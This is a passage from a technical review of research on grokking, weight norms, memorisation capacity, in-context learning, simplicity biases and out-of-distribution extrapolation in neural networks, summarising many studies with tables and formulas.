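Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is fundamental to grokking. Their result is weaker evidence than it seems about networks that must find a rule themselves, because the teacher network had already learned a closely related rule. With neither a teacher nor weight decay, their networks did not grok within 15,000 steps, even when trained on 30% of the table.

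#### Fixing the size of the weights

Before these results, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had explained grokking in *Omnigrok* (2022) by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. They argued that networks generalise when the norm is moderate, and that the delay is the time the norm takes to fall from a larger value. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) later seemed to support this account, finding that five networks of the same width but different designs had similar norms when they generalised.

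In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the norm itself matters. They found the norm at which a network usually generalises, then rescaled the weights after every training step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the results for addition modulo 59.

| Norm, relative to its usual value | Median steps until generalisation |
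|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks did not need a particular weight norm to generalise, but a larger norm greatly lengthened the delay. At 1.30 times the usual norm, no network generalised before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that large weights prevent grokking. The norm affected the timing much less in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Many transformers include this step, so the link between norm and delay may not carry over to them.

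These results fit the efficiency theory reasonably well. A network with a fixed norm can raise its scores only by using its weights more efficiently, so training still favours efficiency even though the weights cannot shrink.

But how soon a network generalises can depend more on what it represents than on its weight norm. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training term that rewarded internal representations with the correct structure for the task. The fastest network generalised 2.75 times sooner than it did without the term, although the term raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. None of the 20 runs with a term that rewarded a shuffled structure generalised, nor did any of the 15 runs that reproduced the larger norms without such a term.

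### Compression after the rule is learned

Some compression happens after the network has learned the rule. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the squared weights fell gradually while the rule was forming, then more sharply as the memorised answers disappeared. Compression therefore began before test accuracy improved, but much of it removed memorised answers that the network no longer needed.

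Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested whether a network needs weight decay to keep a rule it has learned. The task was to read a string of matched parentheses and report how deeply nested each position is. Xu trained small transformers on 50 strings until they grokked, then continued training from that point with different amounts of weight decay.

| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Linear probe for depth (R²) |
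|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 | 0.90 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.71 |

Without weight decay, the norm more than doubled but accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Xu concludes that weight decay drives the compression after grokking rather than the generalisation itself. That may be true once a network has learned the rule, but weight decay did affect whether networks learned it. Across four kinds of task, all 24 networks trained with weight decay from the start grokked, and none of the 24 trained without it did. Rounding errors could explain some of those failures.

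The last column shows another case where linear probes can mislead. More weight decay made the nesting depth harder to read with a linear probe, although accuracy rose slightly. A small nonlinear probe recovered the depth almost perfectly in every case, so the network still encoded it, but in a different form.

Weight decay may also matter more over longer training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that grokked as their weights grew, but stopped generalising much later. With a weight decay of only 0.01, test accuracy stayed high. Xu's networks kept the rule until the experiment ended. But their weights had grown considerably by then, so they might have lost the rule with further training.

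## Giving the model more variety than it can memorise

Training data can put compression pressure on a network even if the researcher adds no weight decay, bottleneck or description-length penalty. A network has a limited number of weights, so if the data contain more separate facts than the weights can hold, it must either leave some out or find patterns that cover many of them at once.

### How much a network can store

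Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can memorise by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. The strings contained no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer bits than chance allows, it must have stored part of it.

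One string takes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. For each model, the researchers added up the bits it saved over its training set, then tried larger sets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Across models with up to 20 million weights, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

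The limit also depends on how many times the model trains on each fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight for transformers trained on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit per weight for those trained on each fact 100 times.

Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues had to separate memorising from generalising. They compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the model being tested, the tested model has memorised 40 bits of the passage. If the tested model takes at least as many bits as the reference, it has memorised nothing by this measure.

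As Morris and colleagues added training text, the models memorised more until they were full. Beyond that point the models memorised less, and their loss on new text began to fall. This happened at around 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The researchers suggest that a full model has to share information between passages to save space, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The timing fits their explanation, but the new passages came from the same source as the training text, so a model could also have improved on them by learning common phrases.

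Current language models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token. Some small models now train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026).

### Networks with room to spare

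If networks learned rules only because they lacked the space to memorise, a network with enough space would memorise first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this by training two-layer transformers on half of the division table modulo a prime number. They measured a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per weight. Modulo 113, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits, so a network should need roughly 55,000 weights to do it.

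The smallest networks that learned the whole table had slightly fewer weights than this estimate, so they probably stored something more compact than a list of answers. But many networks with plenty of spare capacity also generalised without memorising first. Only considerably larger ones showed grokking, the delay between memorising and generalising.

Song and Ye explain this by speed. To measure how long memorising takes, they trained the same networks on random answers. The number of passes through the data fitted

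T ≈ 12 e^(11.1 f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. A network that would be 10% full needs about 37 passes, and one that would be half full needs about 3,100. If learning the rule takes fewer passes than memorising, the network generalises without a delay. The size at which the two times were equal roughly predicted the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

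More data can therefore favour the rule long before the network runs out of capacity, because memorising slows down as the network fills. The fitted curves implied that no network would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the network sizes that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs. This threshold depends on whether the network learns the rule before it memorises the data, unlike the critical dataset size under weight decay, which depends on which solution needs smaller weights.

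### Memorising tasks instead of examples

A network can also memorise tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input sequence held up to 16 pairs (x, y) that followed

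y = w · x + noise

where x and w are lists of eight numbers. The sequence did not include w, and the transformer had to predict each y from the pairs before it. The researchers drew M different lists w at random before training and used only those. The values of x and the noise were new every time, so the transformer never saw the same sequence twice, but it could memorise the M tasks.

There are two ideal ways to estimate w. The memorising method averages the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

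ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method is ridge regression, which fits w to the examples and pulls it slightly toward zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

In this formula, X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is defined by a single number, its slope w. The training tasks had slopes of 1, 2 and 5, and a new task has a slope of 3. Given the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and σ² = 0.25, the memorising method estimates w as 2.00, the closest stored slope, while ridge regression gives 15/5.25 ≈ 2.86.

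Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss for any finite number of tasks M. Longer training brought the transformer closer to memorising up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible. Raventós and colleagues also compared the transformer with a version of the memorising method that blurs the stored tasks by the best possible amount. The transformer did better, so it was not simply remembering the tasks imprecisely.

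Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold. Doubling the length of w only about doubled it, even though the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the length.

The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) restricted the training tasks to one region of a sphere of possible tasks. The transformers solved tasks on the opposite side only if the region reached about 120° from its centre. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), transformers generalised to new combinations of the directions in which their training tasks varied, but not to directions outside them.

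### A general solution that does not last

Networks can also learn the general method first and lose it later, the reverse of grokking. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues observed this in a similar regression experiment, reported in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). Transformers trained on very few tasks memorised them from the start. With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising, and their errors on new tasks fell and then rose. With 362 tasks or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

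Lack of storage probably doesn't explain that last result. At 20 bits per number, 362 tasks take about 58,000 bits. The transformer had 2.65 million weights, which at 3.6 bits each could hold about 9.5 million bits. However, the memorising method also has to compare the examples with every stored task, which may be harder for a two-layer transformer than storing the tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorising and general methods. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

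η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorising. K_mem and K_gen are the description lengths of the two methods. When η is positive, memorising dominates.

The formula is based on two assumptions. The first is that loss falls as a power of the amount of training, so the evidence for memorising grows as N^(1−α) instead of N. The second is that a transformer is initially biased towards simple methods, so that a method of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). Wurgaft and colleagues estimated K by compressing each method's program and data with ordinary file compressors, and obtained α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions.

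Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours the general method. As N grows, the advantage in fit eventually outweighs it. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2 / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. It raises K_mem, because there is more to store, and it reduces ΔL, because a long list of tasks covers the possibilities almost as well as the general method does.

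In the break-even calculation for orbits, more data eventually favoured the fuller law. But here, knowing the list of tasks saves bits on every sequence, because the training data come from that list. With enough training, memorising the list therefore gives better compression than learning the general rule.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three problems: regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. In the urn problem, the memorising method works out which training urn the balls probably came from, while the general method counts the colours drawn so far. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, though only on the kinds of sequence used in training. Wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted β, meaning they penalised complexity less.

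The close fit supports the idea that the penalty grows with complexity. It is weaker evidence that file compressors measure the complexity that matters to a transformer, because the fitted exponent β can absorb much of the error. Wurgaft and colleagues call this assumed link a crucial limitation.

Carroll and colleagues measured complexity differently, with the local learning coefficient λ, which counts only the precision in the weights that affects the loss. By the theory behind it, training on n examples favours the general method as long as

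n (L_gen − L_mem) < (λ_mem − λ_gen) ln n

where L is the loss of each method. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 20. At n = 10,000, the two sides are 100 and 184, so the general method wins. At n = 100,000, they are 1,000 and 230, and memorising wins. As the theory requires, the λ of the memorising transformers rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary general solution first appeared. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect.

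Both formulas imply that the model always memorises eventually, however many tasks there are. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above their threshold, even after 2 million training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that models trained on many tasks in the urn problem slowly drifted toward memorising. More recent work has not settled the question. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a level of variety above which a transformer never switches to memorising. In the theory of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), more variety makes the general phase longer but not permanent.

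### Choosing the simpler of two rules

Training on tasks of varying complexity can teach a transformer to prefer simple explanations. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on two kinds of random sequence. In an order-1 Markov chain, each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the previous three. An order-3 rule can describe any order-1 sequence by ignoring the two older symbols. Yet when given an order-1 sequence, the transformers based their predictions on the previous symbol alone.

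An ideal predictor would do the same, because a more flexible rule spreads its probability over more possible sequences. For a sequence of T symbols from a set of V, the probability that order s gives to the sequence is approximately

log₂ p(sequence | s) ≈ log₂ p(sequence | best-fitting rule of order s) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log₂ T

The last term is the same penalty per parameter as in the MDL principle. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, it comes to about 25 bits for order 1 and 222 bits for order 3. Both rules fit an order-1 sequence about equally well, so the smaller penalty strongly favours the order-1 rule. On an order-3 sequence, the order-3 rule's better fit soon offsets its larger penalty.

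Regression gave a cleaner test. In the simple tasks, half of the numbers in w were zero. When there were enough examples to determine only half of w, a simple and a complex solution could both fit every example exactly and still predict different answers for the next input. The transformers' predictions were closer to the simple solution's.

But they had learned this preference from the mixture of training tasks. Transformers do not automatically use the simplest rule that fits their input. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the models still used order-3 statistics for order-1 sequences.

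The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples that fitted both of two rules, one that copied the first binary digit and one that took the majority of three others. On new inputs where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly copied the first digit. It used the majority rule more often when only that rule fitted the examples. Deora and colleagues suggest that the preference may be inherent in transformers trained on diverse tasks. It could also arise because copying is more common than majority voting in GPT-4's training text.

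### Recovering hidden variables from many tasks

A network might solve many tasks without representing the variables behind the data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the simplest solution must recover those variables.

In this setting, hidden variables z₁, …, z_d, each −1 or 1, generate the observed data through a reversible scrambling function. Any function of these variables can be written as a sum of products, such as 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂. Its degree is the number of variables in its longest product, here two. The network first computes a representation of the data, then uses it to solve every task. A network with a low-degree bias learns the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and the answers.

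Two of their results are negative. With only one task, computing the answer through a representation never has a lower total degree than computing it directly from the data. With many tasks drawn evenly from all possible functions, every representation that keeps all the information does equally well on average.

The tie breaks when simple tasks are more common. For example, the true variables z₁ and z₂ could instead be represented as a = z₁ and b = z₁z₂. This alternative keeps all the information, since ab = z₂.

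| Task | Degree using z₁ and z₂ | Degree using a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 3z₁ + 2z₂ | 1 | 2, as 3a + 2ab |
| 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂ | 2 | 2, as 3a + 2ab + b |

Most functions of two variables contain a product of both, so they have degree 2 in either representation. Tasks with a lower degree in the true variables favour those variables. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the training mixture gives some extra probability to low-degree tasks, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution of lowest total degree recovers every hidden variable, though possibly in a different order or with reversed signs.

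The theorem assumes that every combination of hidden variables can occur and that the network solves all its tasks exactly. It also assumes that some tasks have degree 1, though the authors suspect this is often unnecessary. Above all, it assumes that training finds the solution of lowest degree, but does not prove that gradient descent does so. The simplest solution may also have the wrong variables if the network's building blocks make a different set of functions simple.

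Having a low degree is also different from having a short description. A very short program can compute parity, but parity has the highest possible degree because its value depends on the product of all the digits. A bias towards low degree would therefore steer a network away from parity, even where a description-length penalty would favour it.

In a small physics experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of thrown and colliding objects. They replaced some of its activation functions with ones that make polynomials easier to compute. On speeds and sizes outside the training range, the modified transformer had lower errors than the ordinary one, although both had almost no training error. The path of a thrown object is a quadratic function of time, so the new functions suited the task. The researchers did not examine whether the network represented the objects'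 speeds or masses.

### Compression in large language models

The broadest evidence from language models is about their activations. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the information bottleneck to models trained on internet text. They estimated how much the activations Z reveal about the input text X and about the text that follows, Y, then calculated the ratio

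I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

A ratio near 1 means that almost everything the activations retain about the input is useful for prediction.

OLMo 2 is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the version with 7 billion weights, the activations first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input, and the ratio rose toward 1. The version with 32 billion weights followed a similar path, but the one with 1 billion moved slowly away from the ideal. Fewer weights therefore do not always mean more compression. Limiting how much a network can store in its weights need not reduce how much its activations retain about an input.

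Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. It predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions. The models differed in training data and methods, which could have affected both compression and scores.

Earlier measurements of compression depended heavily on how researchers sorted activations into bins. Conklin and colleagues first scale all activations to the same length, so larger activations cannot look like compression. They still treat their results as comparisons on a fixed sample of text, not as estimates of the true amount of information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that training may not reach the ideal bottleneck, and cites studies that found very rich information even in late layers.

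These results are much stronger evidence of efficient coding than of learning laws. Conklin and colleagues could estimate information only for stretches of up to four tokens, because most longer stretches are too rare to count. The rule behind a chess game or a long calculation usually involves many more tokens than that. A model could score well on their measure just by efficiently encoding which words tend to follow which.

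## Whether learned rules hold outside the training data

A network that fits its training data and has a short description will also do well on new data from the same source. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the theorem behind this claim. Let K be the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code that the researcher fixed before training, and n the number of training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

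expected error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where each error is the share of wrong answers. The proof starts with a single fixed function. The chance that its error on n independent examples falls more than ε below its expected error is at most e^(−2nε²). The researcher accepts a total failure probability of δ and gives each function a share of δ2^(−K), so longer descriptions get smaller shares. Setting the two quantities equal and solving for ε gives the square root.

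The hand-built parity network took 870 bits to describe. With 100,000 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on its expected error is 5.5%. The formula for the bound does not include the number of weights, so the bound can be informative even for networks with far more weights than examples, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) points out.

But the guarantee covers only data like the training data. The proof compares a sample with the source it came from, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) also requires the examples to be independent. A second parity program could be correct for strings of up to 20 digits and output "even" for anything longer. If the cut-off adds 30 bits, the bound rises only from 5.5% to 5.6%, even though the program is wrong on half of all longer strings.

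### When the simplest rule must extend

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) gives a stronger result for an idealised learner that tries programs in order of increasing complexity and keeps the first one that labels every training string correctly. If complexity means program length, the learner follows the MDL principle with no errors allowed. The training data are all binary strings up to some length N, and the learner succeeds if its program is also correct on every longer string.

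The required N depends on the string length up to which two different rules can agree. If two rules of complexity at most c agree on every string up to length N, no learner can tell which one produced the data. Once N is large enough to separate every pair of different rules within that complexity limit, each wrong rule that is as simple as the true one fails on some training string, so the learner must return the true rule.

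Finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states, are a simple case. Strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough to identify a rule with c states. Parity needs only two states, one for even and one for odd, so strings up to length 2 are enough. The program with the 20-digit cut-off would need about 40 states because it also has to count digits, so this learner would never choose it over plain parity.

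For context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets of any depth, the learner still succeeds eventually, but no algorithm can calculate a sufficient N from the size of the grammar. If one could, we could tell whether any two grammars generate the same strings by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and no algorithm can solve that problem in general. Chen and colleagues also studied simple counting programs that transformers can run. With one layer, the required length grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. With two layers, the upper bound is a power of that number, and the exponent grows with the number of attention heads. Even a learner that always finds the simplest rule that fits its data might therefore need impractically long training strings.

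Real training is further from this ideal because gradient descent does not try programs in order of complexity. Even for finite automata, finding the smallest one that fits the data can take an impractical amount of computation.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an agent generalises well and work out what it must have learned. The agent makes one decision, such as a prediction, in an environment of causes and effects. Someone then intervenes by fixing or shifting some of the environment's variables, possibly at random, and the agent makes the best decision it can under the new conditions.

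If the agent decides optimally under every such intervention, its decisions reveal the causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including the probabilities. For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on 80% of the time. If someone forces it off with probability q, the chance that it is on becomes 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "on" to "off" at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent's guess change at that point can calculate the original 80%. The proof applies this method to every variable and connection. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

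The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, which includes prediction but excludes most robot control. It also requires good decisions under far more interventions than any experiment tests. An observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's behaviour, but that does not show that the agent has internal variables corresponding to it. The proof does not involve compression, so it cannot show that compression pressure would produce such an agent.

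### Recurrent networks on parity

In the streaming version of the parity task, a network reads the digits one at a time and updates its answer after each one. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to ten digits. The trained network gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 digits.

To find out how, the researchers treated each distinct set of activations as one state of an automaton. Early in training, each string had its own state, which amounts to memorising. The states began to merge around the time the training loss reached zero. Once only a finite set of states remained, and every transition from a state in the set led to another state in the set or back to itself, accuracy jumped on strings of all lengths at once.

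The explanation involves no weight decay or other penalty. If two strings require the same output and have similar activations, but the network answers only one correctly, moving the other string's activations closer to the first's also moves its output toward the right answer. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two together. The theory predicts that two states merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Merging also required enough data and small initial weights. Without them, the network fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than guessing on strings of 100 digits.

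The merging compresses the network's states without any added compression pressure, but the result is still much longer than the shortest description. The final automaton computed parity exactly, but it had many duplicate states beyond the two that parity needs.

The same mechanism does not carry over easily to transformers. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so if two strings produce the same activations, it treats them alike from then on. Transformers have no such update. Van Rossem and Saxe cite earlier experiments in which transformers handled parity strings somewhat longer than those in training, but not strings of arbitrary length.

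### Sharing weights between layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether grokking produces rules that extend to new cases. They trained transformers on two tasks that required reasoning with facts stored in the weights. The composition task was to chain two facts, such as who Anna's mother is and where that person was born. The comparison task was to compare two items, such as which of two people is older. The transformers learned both skills, but only by grokking. On examples outside the training distribution, they succeeded at comparison but failed at composition.

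*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) offers an explanation. A standard transformer looks up facts in its early layers. By the time it has identified Anna's mother, the computation has reached later layers, whose weights differ from those of the early ones. Comparison probably avoids this problem because its two look-ups are independent and can happen at the same time. If all layers share the same weights, a later layer can repeat the look-up, and such transformers do compose facts correctly in unseen cases. However, the circuit they learn may not transfer to new facts as well as expected.

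Sharing weights also shortens a network's description, since twelve layers with shared weights need about a twelfth as many numbers. But sharing is thought to help with composition by letting the network reuse stored facts, so it is unclear whether the shorter description itself helps.

#### Adding loops

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, to follow a trail through a sequence of symbols. Starting from the last symbol, the model finds that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, moves to the position just after it, and repeats this until it has made four jumps. The models trained on sequences where the four visited positions added up to an even number, and the off-distribution test used sequences where the sum was odd.

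In-distribution accuracy reached nearly 100% with about two loops, while off-distribution accuracy kept improving up to about 44. A researcher who relied on in-distribution tests would have stopped far too early. The shift was fairly mild, though, because the test didn't use longer sequences or more jumps than training did.

Adding loops does not add weights, so the number of weights can't explain the gain. One of the paper's theoretical explanations is that looping restricts which functions the model can learn. Suppose the true rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, and the training data include only the moves from 0 and 1. An unrestricted network could fit these data and send 2 to any of the three numbers. If the rule must be the same step applied four times, the only one that fits the data sends 2 to 0.

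- Sending 2 to itself becomes impossible. Any step on three numbers enters a repeating cycle within two moves, so the number reached from 0 after four moves, which is 1, must be on a cycle. But this rule moves 1 to 2 and never back.
- Sending 2 to 1 becomes impossible too. The numbers 1 and 2 would have to trade places, and a step that swaps them puts both back after four moves.

Only the true rule is left. With five applications instead of four, the swap becomes possible again, so extra loops do not always help.

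Xue and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve polynomial equations under different limits on the number of tokens it could use for reasoning. Accuracy on new equations peaked at a limit of 256 tokens, while accuracy on a different task, evaluating arithmetic expressions, kept improving up to 4,096. Models with tight limits learned to answer with little working, so in this case the pressure to be brief favoured a method that transferred worse. The staged cellular-automaton models had also needed enough intermediate steps to apply their rule.

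### Sorting by the wrong route

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined whether a network that sorts correctly uses the method it was supposed to learn. The method was insertion sort, which takes numbers one at a time and moves each one left past any larger ones. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard network on lists of 16 numbers, with supervision on every intermediate step as well as on the final order.

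The network learned the final order but predicted the intermediate steps poorly. When the researchers decoded its activations early, 32 of 64 test lists were already sorted at step 4, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. So the network sorted the lists another way, even though its training included the correct steps.

The researchers' own model uses a severe bottleneck. Between steps, each position in the list keeps only its number and one of six labels, written in four bits. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the model sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. The bottleneck alone did not produce this result. Without an extra training signal marking the end of each insertion, the model sorted no lists, even at length 16. The researchers also supplied the correct labels during training and the result of every comparison between neighbouring numbers.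 They had therefore given the model most of the rule that it applied to longer lists.

### Physics under changed conditions

Christou and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting a pendulum's motion from a pair of images. The baseline, based on V-JEPA 2, repeatedly predicts its own next latent state. The alternative estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from the images, then advances them with an equation of motion whose energy function and friction term are learned. For a frictionless pendulum, the average angle error over 400 steps was 0.88 radians with the baseline and 0.22 radians with the equation of motion.

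Another test, on a pendulum with friction, changed the physical conditions without retraining. The table shows the error in acceleration, in radians per second squared.

| Conditions | Latent prediction | Learned equation of motion |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10.12 | 0.41 |
| Longer rod | 9.91 | 2.74 |
| Doubled mass | 10.48 | 1.65 |

The equation of motion remained much more accurate than the baseline, but its error grew four- to sevenfold. The new length or mass was not an input, so the equation still described the old pendulum. The baseline's error hardly changed because it was already very large.

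For the frictionless pendulum, the researchers also replaced the energy function with an unconstrained network that predicted acceleration, keeping the same training labels and time-stepping method. This network's angle error was 0.25 radians, compared with 0.21 with the energy function. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore seems to come from learning accelerations and stepping an equation forward in time. The energy function mainly helped to conserve energy, reducing the drift about 39-fold.

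A transformer that predicted planets' positions was also trained to report each planet's angular momentum. Over five training runs, this side task lowered the average squared position error from 0.86 to 0.14, while reporting a quantity that is not conserved raised it to 2.02. But when velocities and masses were included as inputs, the model with the angular-momentum task did better than the one without it in only three of five runs.

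Some of their other models also predicted the direction of the force better than the plain transformer did after the star's mass doubled. But the direction does not depend on the mass, so this is not evidence that the models had learned how the force grows with mass.

#### Intervening on a parameter

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, built much more into their models. They simulated charged particles on a ring, an electromagnetic field on a grid, and shallow water. Their models had about 9,000 weights and a fixed general form, in which a learned energy drives the motion and a separate channel can remove energy but never add it. The researchers also specified how the parameter θ that they would later change, such as charge or gravity, enters the equations:

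rate of change = θ g(z) + h(z)

Here z is the state of the system, and the model learns the functions g and h. If both are correct, the model can handle a new θ by substituting its value. Training at a single θ determines only the sum, so the rest of the imposed structure has to separate g from h.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the charge, the structured model followed the new motion in all ten training runs on both electromagnetic systems, the ring and the grid. Unconstrained networks of the same size did so in two of ten runs on the ring and four of ten on the grid. Every trajectory in the ring's training data rotated in the same direction, and the unconstrained networks kept predicting that direction after the charge was reversed. When the researchers raised gravity from 1.0 to 1.5 in the water system, the structured model remained almost exact, with an error of 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹,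 while the unconstrained network's error was about 2,500.

Even at sizes up to 100 million weights, none of the four families of unconstrained models responded reliably to the reversed charge, although the researchers call their scaling results inconclusive.

The structured models failed where the researchers had not specified how a parameter enters the equations. Changing the width of the particles on the ring raised the error 111-fold, and changing an exponent in the water's pressure law raised it about a billionfold. Models given the missing formula succeeded. The unconstrained networks' failures on charge and gravity are also partly due to the test design, since their training data didn't show the effect of changing either value.

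#### Choosing the variables

Data from a limited range may fit several laws that disagree outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two such laws. Suppose their predictions differ by a typical amount ε within the training range, and each of n measurements has noise σ. For at least one of the laws, the chance of identifying it correctly when it is true is at most

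Φ( √n ε / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and a difference one fiftieth as large as the noise, this is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A preference for the simpler law does not escape the limit, because it gives the wrong answer whenever the more complicated law is true.

They tested extrapolation on real planets from NASA's exoplanet archive. The task was to predict a planet's orbital period T from its distance a and its star's mass M. By Kepler's third law,

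log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant

so the relation is a straight line in logarithms. The models trained on 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the Earth's distance from the sun, and the off-distribution test used 481 planets farther out.

| Inputs | Model | Error on close planets | Error on distant planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a and log M | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
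| log a and log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a and log M | SINDy (search for a short formula) | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Better inputs helped the neural network only a little. Extrapolating well required both the right variables and a model that continues straight lines beyond the data. The linear fit recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, very close to the 1.5 and −0.5 in Kepler's law. The fit's three numbers are a far shorter description than the network's weights, but training did not lead the network to a solution that extrapolated as well.

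In other tests, changing only the inputs improved results outside the training data. A network trained to compute sin x for x between −π and π had an error of 156% on the next full cycle. With sin x and cos x as inputs, its error was 0.3%, but sin x is itself the answer. In a less trivial case, a network that detected tumours in tissue images did much worse on images from a new hospital. Adjusting every image to a common staining colour raised its score from 0.754 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

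Aguilar and colleagues also suggest choosing between candidate inputs by testing them on data just outside the training range. In 100 trials for each of three random seeds, this method always picked the periodic inputs for sin x. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests only inside the range, picked them 81% of the time.

### Generic pressure or built-in structure
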